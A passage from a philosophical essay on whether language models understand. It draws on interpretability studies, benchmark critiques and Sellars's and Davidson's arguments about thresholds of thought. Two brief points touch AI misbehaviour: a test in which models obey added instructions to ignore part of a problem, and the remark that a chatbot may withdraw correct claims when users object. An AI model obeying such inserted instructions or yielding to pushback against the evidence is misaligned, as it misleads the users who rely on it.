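where *k* is the speed of the circle. The right answer always gets 1, the highest possible value. On the slowest circle, though, 14 gets 0.998, which is hard to tell apart from the 1 that 13 gets. On a circle 40 times as fast, 14 would get −0.61, but 61 would get 0.998. The network solves this by adding the scores from five circles of different speeds, since only 13 does well on all of them.

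Beckmann and Queloz argue that this meets the main conditions philosophers have set for understanding why something is so. The method rests on facts of geometry, covers every case and replaces a long list of separate sums with one principle. An obvious objection is that a clock also adds hours by turning, and nobody thinks a clock understands addition. The network learned its method from examples, whereas a clockmaker designed the clock. That makes the learning impressive, but two devices that work in the same way would seem to understand addition to the same extent, whatever their origins.

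Success at prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has found the principle behind what it predicts. Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets accurately decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force,

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, and r is the distance between them. In another part of their 2025 work, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted them very well. They then gave it a little extra training to output the forces on the planets, and looked for the simplest formula that fitted its answers. The result wasn't Newton's law. It was a complicated formula that made no physical sense, and the formula changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

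The network had therefore learned to predict orbits without learning anything that made forces easy to work out. This isn't very surprising, because its training rewarded only correct positions. It was also a specialised network that had not been trained on physics texts, while a chatbot can state Newton's law and apply it to a problem. But the result counts against the common argument that a system that predicts something well enough must have learned what produces it.

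### A mixture of mechanisms

Beckmann and Queloz try to make sense of these findings by treating understanding as a grasp of connections. Each of their three tiers covers a different kind of connection:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge does this for names, descriptions and pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things with facts about them, such as the bridge with San Francisco. It can also keep track of changes, as the Othello network does with its board.
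- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that explains them, as the circles do for addition that wraps around.

On their view, a network can have any of these and still rely on much cruder methods. If someone asks a model which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path responds to "Michael Jordan" and makes "basketball" more likely. Another responds only to words such as "plays" and "sport", and makes both "basketball" and "football" more likely. The answer depends on the combined effect of the paths, and the network seems to have no mechanism for selecting the more reliable one.

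This can lead a model to go wrong even when it contains the right method. Researchers have found circuitry that checks whether an argument is valid regardless of its subject. Yet models are less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than one that apples are fruits, because other parts of the network respond to how plausible the statements are. People make the same kind of mistake, but Beckmann and Queloz think that people, unlike models, can notice a bad shortcut, override it and look for a simpler explanation that covers more cases.

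There is some evidence that researchers can separate the mechanisms a model uses for recall from those it uses for reasoning. Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered only to particular inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and at answering factual questions from memory, but it could still reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. So memorised text doesn't account for everything the model did.

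A mixture like this would also explain why the car-wash errand shifted models' answers by about the same amount at every distance. One mechanism may have responded to the errand and another to the distance, and the network may have added the results. But nobody has traced these answers through a network, so this is only a guess.

### What could Searle accept?

Searle could accept the results of all these experiments, since he never denied that programs have complicated inner workings. He would say that a state labelled "Texas" is one more formal symbol, and that the researchers gave it that label.

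The experiments count against his claim that the symbols could equally well be chess moves or stock-market predictions, because some interpretations are much better than others at predicting what the model will do. Researchers who interpret a state as "spider" can predict that replacing it with "ant" will change the model's answer from 8 to 6. Someone who took the state for a share price would have no reason to expect this.

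That isn't enough to show what the states are about. If you reflect an Othello board across the A1–H8 diagonal, every legal game becomes another legal game, so the pattern of legal moves fits the original board and its reflection equally well. It also fits a game people play with coins, or one that exists only as a list of moves. This is Newman's problem again. To say that the network's states are about one of these rather than another, we need something beyond their structure, such as the history of the training data or the function that training gave them.

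Searle said that his Chinese-speaking half would know only which squiggle follows which. That also looks less plausible as an account of a language model. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Before it answered 大 ("big"), the English words "big" and "bigger" were active in its middle layers. When the researchers replaced them with "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). The model got from one character to the other by using something that Chinese shares with English. Searle could reply that sharing helps only if one of the languages already means something to the system. English meant something to him because he knew what hamburgers were, but he would deny that either language means anything to a model.

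Kim thinks that trained networks weaken the intuition behind the Chinese room, but grants that tracking a structure isn't the same as grasping it. A thermostat tracks the temperature without understanding heat. A language model can use one state in more ways than a thermostat can, since its state for France affects what it outputs about capitals, languages and continents. Beckmann and Queloz consider such connections a large part of understanding. Searle thought that a system could have all of them and understand nothing, so finding more connections inside the network wouldn't have changed his mind.

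## What successes and failures on tests show

Researchers have traced only a few of the mechanisms inside language models, so most claims about what models understand still rest on tests. Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, an underlying ability, from *performance*, how someone does on a particular occasion. A pupil can perform above her competence if she has seen the exam beforehand, or below it if she has a fever.

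Millière and Buckner describe two ways for a model to give right answers for the wrong reasons. The questions may have appeared in its training text, or it may rely on a shortcut. A program that matched each verb to the nearest noun would often be right, but it would follow "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". Researchers can rule out some shortcuts by controlling a model's training text. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues trained models only on text in which every subject stood next to its verb. The models still chose the right verb when many words separated the two.

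Researchers can also change a familiar problem slightly. A model that has memorised the riddle about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers may say that they weigh the same even when the question is changed to two kilograms of feathers. Wrong answers can mislead too, because a model may work out the right answer but write it in a format that the marking program doesn't accept.

### Defining a concept and using it

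GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, but when it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme. It then seemed to recognise that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this pattern after Potemkin villages, façades that look like real villages.

They start from the fact that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will define it wrongly and will also write haikus that are wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore find out whether a person understands haikus by asking a few well-chosen questions, which Mancoridis and colleagues call a *keystone*. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts examples and definitions into correct and incorrect, and they call the right interpretation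 f\*. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a human might have,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question on a test of a concept correctly but its interpretation of the concept is still wrong. An exam that works for people may then be poor evidence of what the model understands.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But even after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at each of two tasks: producing an example that met given constraints and editing one as asked. They misjudged whether an example fitted the concept roughly 27% of the time, where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

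In another test, models produced examples and later judged them without being told where they came from. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so in fewer than 2%. This kind of incoherence therefore varies between language models.

The comparison with people is the weakest part of the study. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make, rather than with people's scores on the same tasks. But many people who can define a Shakespearean sonnet would still write one badly.

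Nobody seems to have repeated the study on the leading models of 2026, but a similar gap appears in newer work on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using this information, for example to predict what the character will do. On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the first kind correctly but only 27.5% of the second. On another set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points. Changing the prompt closed part of the gap, so some of the wrong answers were not due to a lack of ability.

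*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reports that current models handle altered versions of such stories better than GPT-3 did, although two of the alterations are still difficult. A version of Claude that reasoned before answering did significantly better than one that didn't.

### Facts learned in one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) describes the experiment, in which the researchers invented celebrities and trained models on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they then gave a model the description, it was no more likely to produce "Daphne Barrington" than random words.

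*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that reversing a sentence isn't always valid. "Paul is a dentist" doesn't imply that any given dentist is Paul. But each description in the experiment fitted only one celebrity, so anyone who had learned who directed the film should have been able to name the director.

The failure seems to come from the way models learn. Training on the sentence about Barrington rewards a model for producing the film after the name, but never for producing the name after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that in a simplified network, training in one direction leaves the weights needed for the reverse direction at zero. Other training methods do better. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with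 a different training objective, got about 80% right on a reversal task where Llama got none right.

A model with better scores may still not have learned one fact it can use in both directions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the name. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions separately, as a person might memorise "Paris, capital of France" and "France, capital Paris" without noticing that they mean the same thing.

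Researchers were therefore still studying the curse in 2026, but mostly in models they had trained for the purpose. It is hard to detect in a leading chatbot, because the chatbot's training text probably states any well-known fact in both directions. A model can usually reverse a fact that appears in the conversation, which suggests that it understands what "is the director of" means but has trouble retrieving the fact from its weights. People have a milder version of this problem. Many can say which line of a song comes next but struggle to say which came before.

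### Changed numbers and small kiwis

In one math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but the models o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 problems from a popular test of school arithmetic and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions than on the originals. Adding an irrelevant clause, such as one saying that some kiwis were small, cut accuracy by up to 65%. Several models did no better after seeing eight worked versions of the same problem without the extra clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate the steps of solutions in their training data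 instead of reasoning.

The result for changed numbers now looks weaker. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers, which accounted for the change in four of the eight. In five of the eight, the difference was no longer significant with any of four other prompts, including one that only reworded the worked examples. With only 100 original problems, a small but real drop could easily fail to reach significance. But these results give little support to a general claim that models can't reason.

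Długosz and colleagues didn't retest the irrelevant clauses, but Golsefid (2026) did in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, using the same 100 problems and four models from 2024 and 2025. Irrelevant context reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to less than 80% of its normal level, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well. So not all language models make the kiwi mistake, although these results don't cover the leading models of 2026.

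All four models did badly on problems with an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility. They were much better at noticing that a problem left out essential information. All four also did badly when Golsefid added instructions that conflicted with the problem, such as a command to ignore part of it. Their failures with conflicting instructions are poor evidence about arithmetic, since a model might understand the problem and still obey the wrong instruction.

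### The Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used this and three other puzzles to test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but nearly always failed with eight, which take 255. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, they began to write less reasoning instead of more. Giving the models the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

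Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the tests instead. In another of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a boat that holds three, and Lawsen pointed out that six or more pairs cannot all cross. The researchers had counted models as failing when they didn't solve these impossible puzzles. But Claude had already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

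Lawsen also argued that models sometimes stop listing moves to keep an answer short, although they could continue. The eight-disk solution needs roughly 2,550 tokens, at about ten tokens a move, and the models could write 64,000, so they would have had to stop by choice rather than for lack of room. Stopping early can't explain all of the failures, however. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that the Apple researchers also reported models breaking the rules and repeating positions.

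A better explanation may be that small errors add up. If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, the chance of getting T moves right in a row is

pᵀ

With *p* = 0.99, this is about 73% for five disks and 8% for eight. Someone could therefore understand the method and still nearly always fail the longer puzzle. This would also explain why telling the models the method didn't help, since they may have already known it and made mistakes carrying it out. A person with a pencil would make mistakes too, though she might notice an illegal move and go back.

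Lawsen asked models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials. Students write this program in introductory programming courses, so the models may have memorised it. Neither the failed lists nor the correct programs are much evidence of whether the models understood the puzzle. The tests used models from early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. A current coding agent could write the program and run it.

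Millière and Buckner warn against judging a model's understanding by its written reasoning. In some studies, the validity of the written steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the answer was right. Some models even did better after training on steps that made no sense.

### Jerry and Paul

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Philosophers call this *systematicity*, and they usually explain it by saying that we work out what a sentence means from its words and how they are combined. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either can't explain systematicity or can explain it only by implementing an ordinary symbol-processing system.

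Current chatbots have no trouble with Jerry and Paul, but they have trained on an enormous number of similar sentences. To rule out memorization, researchers train networks on small artificial languages and hold back some combinations for testing. Standard networks do almost perfectly when a known word appears in a new place in a familiar kind of sentence. In a 2022 study, they failed almost completely when the sentences had a new structure, such as more phrases nested inside one another than in any training example. Researchers later found that the networks had relied on accidental features of the notation used for meanings in the test. With these features removed, the same kind of network did much better.

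In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on a long series of randomly generated mini-languages, so that it had to learn how to pick up a new language from a few examples. Suppose "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles. Someone who then learns that "wif" means a green circle should be able to work out that "wif fep" means three green circles. On new tasks of this kind, the network was as accurate as people and made similar mistakes.

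Critics replied that the model wasn't really systematic. It failed on trivial variations of what it had learned, it was sensitive to which label went with which meaning, and it couldn't handle more repetitions than its training included. If it had understood what repeating something means, one more repetition should have made no difference.

Human systematicity also has limits. Most people can understand "The mouse that the cat bit died", but get lost in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", which applies the same rule twice. Linguists usually say that we know the rule but run out of memory. It seems fair to let defenders of Lake and Baroni's network offer a similar explanation, but they would need evidence that its failures have a similar cause. That network was built for these tasks, so its failures don't tell us whether the large models of 2026 have the same limits.

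### Mistakes that no person would make

Mancoridis and colleagues have a good argument for not trusting a model's exam results in the way we trust a person's. But it takes further argument to show that a model that makes inhuman mistakes doesn't understand. Their definition treats a single wrong judgement about a concept as a failure to understand it, so a poet who misjudges one rhyme when she is tired doesn't understand rhyme. They avoid this conclusion by assuming that people who answer the keystone questions correctly get everything else right, but real people sometimes make mistakes.

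A mistake can also be unlike ours without showing a lack of understanding. An adult learning Finnish makes mistakes that no native speaker would make, but may still understand a good deal of Finnish.

People make some of the same mistakes. In a French experiment from around 1980, researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Many of the children added up the animals. Like the models that subtracted the small kiwis, they seem to have assumed that they had to use every number in a school problem. In Opper's car-wash trial, more than a quarter of the people said they would walk.

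Adults can also explain a rule and then misapply it. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. To check that every card with a vowel has an even number, you have to turn over the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people don't turn over the 7. They do much better at the same problem in a familiar setting, such as checking that everyone drinking beer is old enough. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found that language models were also more accurate on such tasks when the content supported the reasoning, and tended to be less confident about the problems that took people longer.

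If errors like these don't show that people fail to understand "if", they don't by themselves show that models fail to understand it either. Whether the error persists after help is better evidence. Most people see why the 7 matters once somebody explains it, and can use the point on the next set of cards. The models that kept subtracting kiwis after eight worked examples give stronger evidence of a failure to understand, although the examples included no explicit instruction to ignore irrelevant clauses.

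### Problems nobody had solved

Most of these failures come from models released before 2026, and newer models have done well on problems whose answers they can't simply have memorised. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

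A harness is the software that connects a model to the games. The first harness treats every company's model alike, while the second uses features that OpenAI designed for managing what stays in the model's input. Astra may have had an ability that the first harness kept it from showing, or the second harness may have handled part of the task. A test score belongs to a model together with its software, and defenders of the systems reply to Searle would say that understanding also belongs to the whole system.

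Open problems in mathematics are a stricter test, since a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has written. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) describes 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, written by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

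Success of this kind rules out a stored table of answers, like the one in Block's imagined machine, but not every other way of succeeding without understanding. Evolution produced wings and eyes without understanding flight or optics, by trying many variations and keeping what worked. Similarly, a program could generate strings of symbols until Lean accepted one as a proof.

A blind search for a long proof would take far too long, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. A system that finds long proofs must therefore have some way of telling which steps are promising. That ability seems to be a large part of a mathematician's understanding of a subject, and a sceptic who denies that it is understanding should say what is missing.

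*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) helps explain why we find such successes persuasive. It describes understanding as having a mental model that preserves enough of a subject's structure to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would happen if things were different. We care who has such a model because it helps us judge whom to trust on new problems. But the paper also says that reliable success doesn't always come from such a model. We have a fair idea of how else people might succeed, but not of how else a new kind of machine might, so the potemkin argument applies to impressive successes as much as to exam results.

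One way to test whether a model understands its own proof is to question it about the proof. A mathematician who understands a proof can say where it uses each assumption and which parts would still hold if one of them were false. Researchers could remove an assumption, ask the model what still follows, and check its answer in Lean. They could repeat this with many assumptions, much as they varied the distance to the car wash.

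## The case that understanding arrives all at once

People who hold a threshold view claim that a system has no understanding at all until it meets some condition, and that nothing it does before then counts as understanding a little. They can accept that understanding comes in degrees after that, so that a model that answered 80 out of 100 questions about its own proof seems to understand the proof fairly well, though not completely. The best arguments for the threshold view are older than language models and concern how any creature could have begun to think.

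### Why nobody can have just one concept

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, argued that our ancestors must have passed from behaviour without concepts to conceptual thinking in a "holistic" jump, gaining a whole system of concepts rather than one concept after another. He acknowledged that this supported the last stand of the doctrine that God created human beings separately, but he found the conclusion hard to avoid because thinking can be done correctly or incorrectly. Someone who thinks a berry is ripe can have evidence for it and can find out she was wrong, and both involve other thoughts, such as thoughts about what unripe berries look like.

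We can set out the argument in steps:

1. To have a concept is to be able to use it in thoughts that can be correct or incorrect, and that evidence can support or refute.
2. Only other thoughts, which use other concepts, can support or refute a thought.
3. So nobody can have one concept without having others.
4. So nobody can acquire a first concept by itself and add a second later.
5. So anyone who comes to have concepts gets the first ones together, as a system.

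A smoke alarm goes off when there is smoke, but it can't treat the smoke as a reason to think there is a fire, or correct itself when the smoke turns out to be steam. That seems a good reason to say it has no concept of smoke, and making it more accurate wouldn't give it one. Holism, which was a problem for the theory that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, is the main support for a threshold here.

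Sellars also thought the standards had to be shared. In his view, thinking involves relating one's own thoughts to what anyone ought to think, so a thinker has to belong to a group. He allowed that the last survivor of an atomic war could go on thinking, just as one person can play chess against herself.

### The coin in the pocket

Davidson set stricter conditions in *Rational Animals*. He discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's story of a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and runs up a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm said the dog thinks that the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, which is the same tree. A person could believe one without the other, but it is hard to make sense of the question about a dog. It is also unclear whether the dog can think of the oak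 as a tree without general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and burn.

Davidson admits that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he offers an argument with two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

For the first step, Davidson imagines believing that he has a coin in his pocket, then emptying the pocket and finding no coin. He is surprised. A creature could be startled without having any beliefs, but to be surprised he has to recognize that his earlier belief was false, not just replace it with another. That recognition is a belief about a belief. Davidson thinks that having any beliefs requires having many, and that anyone who has them must be open to this kind of surprise.

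The second step is about how a creature could get the idea that its beliefs might be false. Davidson compares this to judging distance. Someone who could never move from one spot would know the direction of a distant tree but not how far away it was, because working that out takes a second sighting from somewhere else. In his view, the idea of an objective world requires a similar *triangulation* between two creatures, each of which reacts both to an object and to the other's reaction. When their reactions don't match, it becomes possible to think that one of them has made a mistake. Language then lets them compare what they think about the object. Davidson doesn't claim to have proved that this is the only way to get the idea of a mistake, writing, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

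In *The Emergence of Thought*, Davidson adds that beliefs require desires, and that intentions require both. None of these states can exist before the others, so they must appear together.

### Which conditions does a language model meet?

Davidson saw no reason in principle why a machine couldn't think. *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004) gives the example of a computer that can tell us that a flight leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. He says the computer doesn't know this, because it has no idea what a flight or a Tuesday is, or where to find Turin. Programmers could easily add those facts, but until the computer had a great many more, along with desires, it would contain information without having a single belief.

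A current chatbot can answer all these questions about the flight and work out that the flight is no use to someone who has to be in London on Monday, so it appears to have a connected system of concepts. The connections have gaps, since GPT-4o often rejected its own examples of a concept, but Davidson requires only enough consistency for the inconsistencies to be exceptions.

A chatbot also seems to meet Sellars's requirement that a thinker apply standards of correctness. It can criticise an argument, cite evidence and withdraw a claim when a user points out a mistake. But if it withdraws correct claims just as readily when users object, it may be responding to the objection rather than to the evidence.

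It is less clear whether a model can be surprised in Davidson's sense. Researchers call the training penalty for a token its "surprisal", but this is closer to being startled, because the calculation adjusts the weights without representing any earlier belief as false. A coding agent is a better example. Suppose it writes that a function returns a list, runs the program, gets an error, and then writes that it was wrong about the function. From the outside, this looks very much like the surprise of finding no coin. The agent may have formed a belief about its earlier belief, or it may only have produced what programmers usually write at that point, and we can't tell which from its words alone.

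Chatbots communicate with people all day, but triangulation also requires an object that both sides react to. Davidson criticised the Turing test for leaving this out. A judge who sees only typed replies can't observe how the machine's words are connected with things, and so can't tell what, if anything, it means by them. A coding agent and a programmer examining the same faulty program do share an object, but Davidson also required the right history. If a computer responded "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in front of its camera, but had never encountered dogs before, he saw no reason to think it meant anything. He doubted that it would help if somebody who knew about dogs had helped make the computer. He would presumably have had similar doubts about a model that learned the word "dog" from text written by people who had encountered dogs.

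It is even harder to show that a machine has desires. Davidson says that a chess computer doesn't want to win in the ordinary sense, because wanting to win involves having other desires that compete with it. The evidence that language models have stable goals is suggestive at best.

A language model therefore comes closer to meeting Sellars's conditions than Davidson's. On Davidson's argument, a system without desires would have no beliefs either, however well it met the other conditions. This conflicts with the view that understanding is graded, on which the model might have much of what understanding requires.

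### Together doesn't mean in an instant

Concepts that depend on each other can still be learned gradually. Suppose a learner could never understand "cat" better than "animal", or "animal" better than "cat". She couldn't learn either one first, but her understanding of both could grow together from almost nothing. Similarly, two people can't be friends unless each is a friend of the other, so neither can become a friend first. It may still take them months to become friends, and there may be no particular day on which it happened.

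The first system of concepts could also be small and incomplete, since step 5 of the argument requires only that the first concepts come as a system. Similarly, children sometimes learn chess by playing with only the pawns. This is a real game with legal and illegal moves, so the pawns already have a role in it, and that role becomes more complicated when the child learns about the other pieces.

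A defender could reply that a handful of connected responses doesn't amount to even a small system of concepts. Davidson thought that having such a system requires a great many beliefs. He says that to wonder whether you are seeing a black snake, you must believe, for example, that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, and that if it is black then it isn't green. But he also says that there is no fixed list of required beliefs. If there is no definite answer to which beliefs a learner needs, or how many, there may be no first moment at which she has enough.

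Davidson's argument is the best-known source for a threshold view, but he didn't claim that the threshold is sharp. He wrote that there is "a continuum of cases" and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins, and elsewhere that thoughtfulness is surely a matter of degree in a developing child. He held that the difference between having some beliefs and having none is dramatic, which it can be even if the border is blurred.

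Sellars also qualified his claim of a jump by distinguishing two images of the world. The *manifest image* is the framework in which we see ourselves as persons who act for reasons, and the *scientific image* explains what we observe by things nobody can perceive, such as particles. He thought the difference between thinkers and their ancestors couldn't be reduced to anything simpler in the manifest image, but in some sense could be in the scientific image. A lecture handout by the philosopher Robert Brandom quotes a later passage in which Sellars compares the concept of a thought to that of castling in chess. Both concepts concern the role something plays, not what it is made of, so thinking could in principle be a process in the brain.

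The comparison also helps explain how a jump could occur without any sudden physical change. A player moves her king and rook smoothly across the board, but under the rules she has either castled or not. Similarly, a network's weights could change in tiny steps while a description in terms of reasons began to apply all at once. If so, Sellars's claim doesn't imply that researchers will find an abrupt change inside a network during training.

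### Describing a half-formed mind

Davidson had another reason to think the beginning of thought was hard to explain. We can describe a baby's movements and nerve activity, and we can describe an adult's beliefs and reasons, but according to Davidson, "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between." A mouse with the right vocal cords could learn to say "cheese" without meaning anything by it. Babies, he says, begin by uttering words in the same way.

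Something can exist even if we lack the words to describe it. If we had only the words "tadpole" and "frog", we would struggle to describe an animal with four legs and a tail, but the animal would still exist. Davidson agreed that the universe doesn't depend on our concepts, but he suspected that the problem was more fundamental than a lack of words.

Suppose a child calls both dogs and horses "dog". She might falsely believe that horses are dogs, or she might use the word to mean something that covers both. If she knows only three words, there may be no fact about which is right, so we can't say what her half-formed belief is. As she learns "horse", "bark" and "neigh", fewer interpretations fit what she says. This suggests that we could describe the stages in between by how far a child's behaviour narrows down the possible interpretations.

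Davidson proposed a similar way to compare languages, based on how we use numbers in measurement. The numbers on a football team's shirts only distinguish the players, so any other set of different numbers would do. The numbers on a scale of hardness must also be in the right order. With weights, we can choose the unit, but after that every number is fixed. In the same way, he says, the more ways there are to translate a language into ours without losing information, the less that language can express.

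Davidson then describes languages of increasing power. The simplest has only names and predicates, and a translator could match its sentences with ours one by one. Adding "and" and "not" makes the number of sentences infinite. Adding "some" and "all" takes what Davidson calls a leap, because the translator now has to find structure inside the simplest sentences and connect their parts with objects. He thought we have no positive evidence that a speaker is saying something about objects until this level. Language models use all these words, so they are well past this level if the form of their sentences counts as evidence. But this series of increasingly expressive languages is also a start on the vocabulary Davidson said was missing.

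In *Demystifying Davidson*, Hutto and Satne (2018) try to ease the tension between Davidson's picture of thought as set apart from nature and his picture of it as part of nature. They use the idea that a mind can be directed at things without having contents that are true or false. On this view, a dog could be after the cat without having any belief about which tree the cat is in.

### Surprised or only startled?

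Animals and infants seem to have some of the abilities on Davidson's list without the others. He accepts that we explain and predict what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better method. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one's movements by saying that it wanted to destroy a plane, and would be wrong. Davidson thinks that attributing beliefs to an animal can be useful even though the animal has none. By Dennett's standard, though, whether the animal has beliefs depends on whether such explanations succeed.

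The philosopher Adina Roskies considers several things Davidson might mean by the concept of belief, and argues that evidence about children and animals counts against him on each. If he means a full understanding that people can have false beliefs, the requirement seems much too strict. In a common test, a boy in a story puts chocolate in a cupboard, and somebody moves it while he is away. Most three-year-olds say he will look for it in its new place. They don't yet seem to understand that he has a false belief, but they surely believe the chocolate has moved.

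Davidson might mean only a sense that things can turn out differently from what one expected. Babies who can't yet talk may have this, since they tend to look longer when a toy goes behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. Davidson could answer that the babies are startled rather than surprised, but then he needs a way to tell the difference that doesn't depend on whether they can talk.

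Davidson faces the same problem with a story by Donald Weiss about Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet who hatches alone on Earth and has no language. Arthur heats a new metal and finds that he can't hammer it into shape. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that Arthur has beliefs if he is surprised, but complains that Weiss's description takes this surprise for granted. But if a real animal did all this, surprise would be a natural explanation. Rejecting it just because the animal had no language would assume the second step of Davidson's argument, which he admits he can't fully prove.

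There are also doubts about the first step. Ulrike Pompe-Alama's commentary, *Roskies' reconstruction of Davidson*, suggests that a creature may need the concept of belief to reflect on its actions and justify them, but not to have beliefs. In *Davidson's Master Argument*, Roskies points out that triangulation doesn't seem to require a rich concept of belief either. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* traces Davidson's conclusions to his habit of approaching belief as someone trying to interpret a stranger would. That may lead him to require too much of a believer. Even if an interpreter needs conversation to find out exactly what a creature believes, the creature may not need conversation to believe it.

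Defenders of the threshold view can reply that animals and babies have abilities different from understanding, not lesser degrees of it. Davidson gives the example of a fly, whose small gyroscopic organs help it dodge a swatter with great precision. A fly that responded even faster and more accurately would be no closer to having the concept of a swatter. Mice are very good at telling cats from other things, but that skill doesn't give them a small part of our concept of a cat.

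This reply seems right about the fly, but it doesn't show that understanding is all-or-nothing. Crawling isn't a low degree of walking, no matter how fast the baby crawls, but babies do walk badly before they walk well. Likewise, even if telling cats from dogs isn't partial understanding, a child's first understanding of "cat" may be partial.

A program that always printed "drive" would understand nothing about the car-wash question, and adding a thousand more programs, each with one fixed answer to some other question, wouldn't change that. But if a model's answer depends on how it connects cars, washing and distance, the argument from holism gives no reason to deny that it understands the question a little, even if it often gets the answer wrong.

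## The case that understanding comes by degrees

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein accepted much the same holism as Sellars, but without the jump. In *On Certainty*, a collection of notes from the end of his life, he says that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions, not a single one, and that light dawns gradually over the whole. At dawn you see the whole room dimly before you see any of it well.

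This is only a comparison, and a defender of the threshold view could say that a learner with a partial grasp doesn't understand anything yet. Supporters of the graded view have to show that a partial grasp is already a little understanding.

### Parts that understand less

Dennett's 2012 *Atlantic* essay, *'A Perfect and Beautiful Machine'*, starts from what he calls competence without comprehension. When Turing began his work, "computers" were people who did calculations for a living, and everyone assumed they had to understand arithmetic. Turing broke their work into steps so simple that people could carry them out without understanding anything. For example, a clerk might struggle to tell 99999999999 from 9999999999 at a glance, but she can cross off one digit from each in turn and see which number runs out first.

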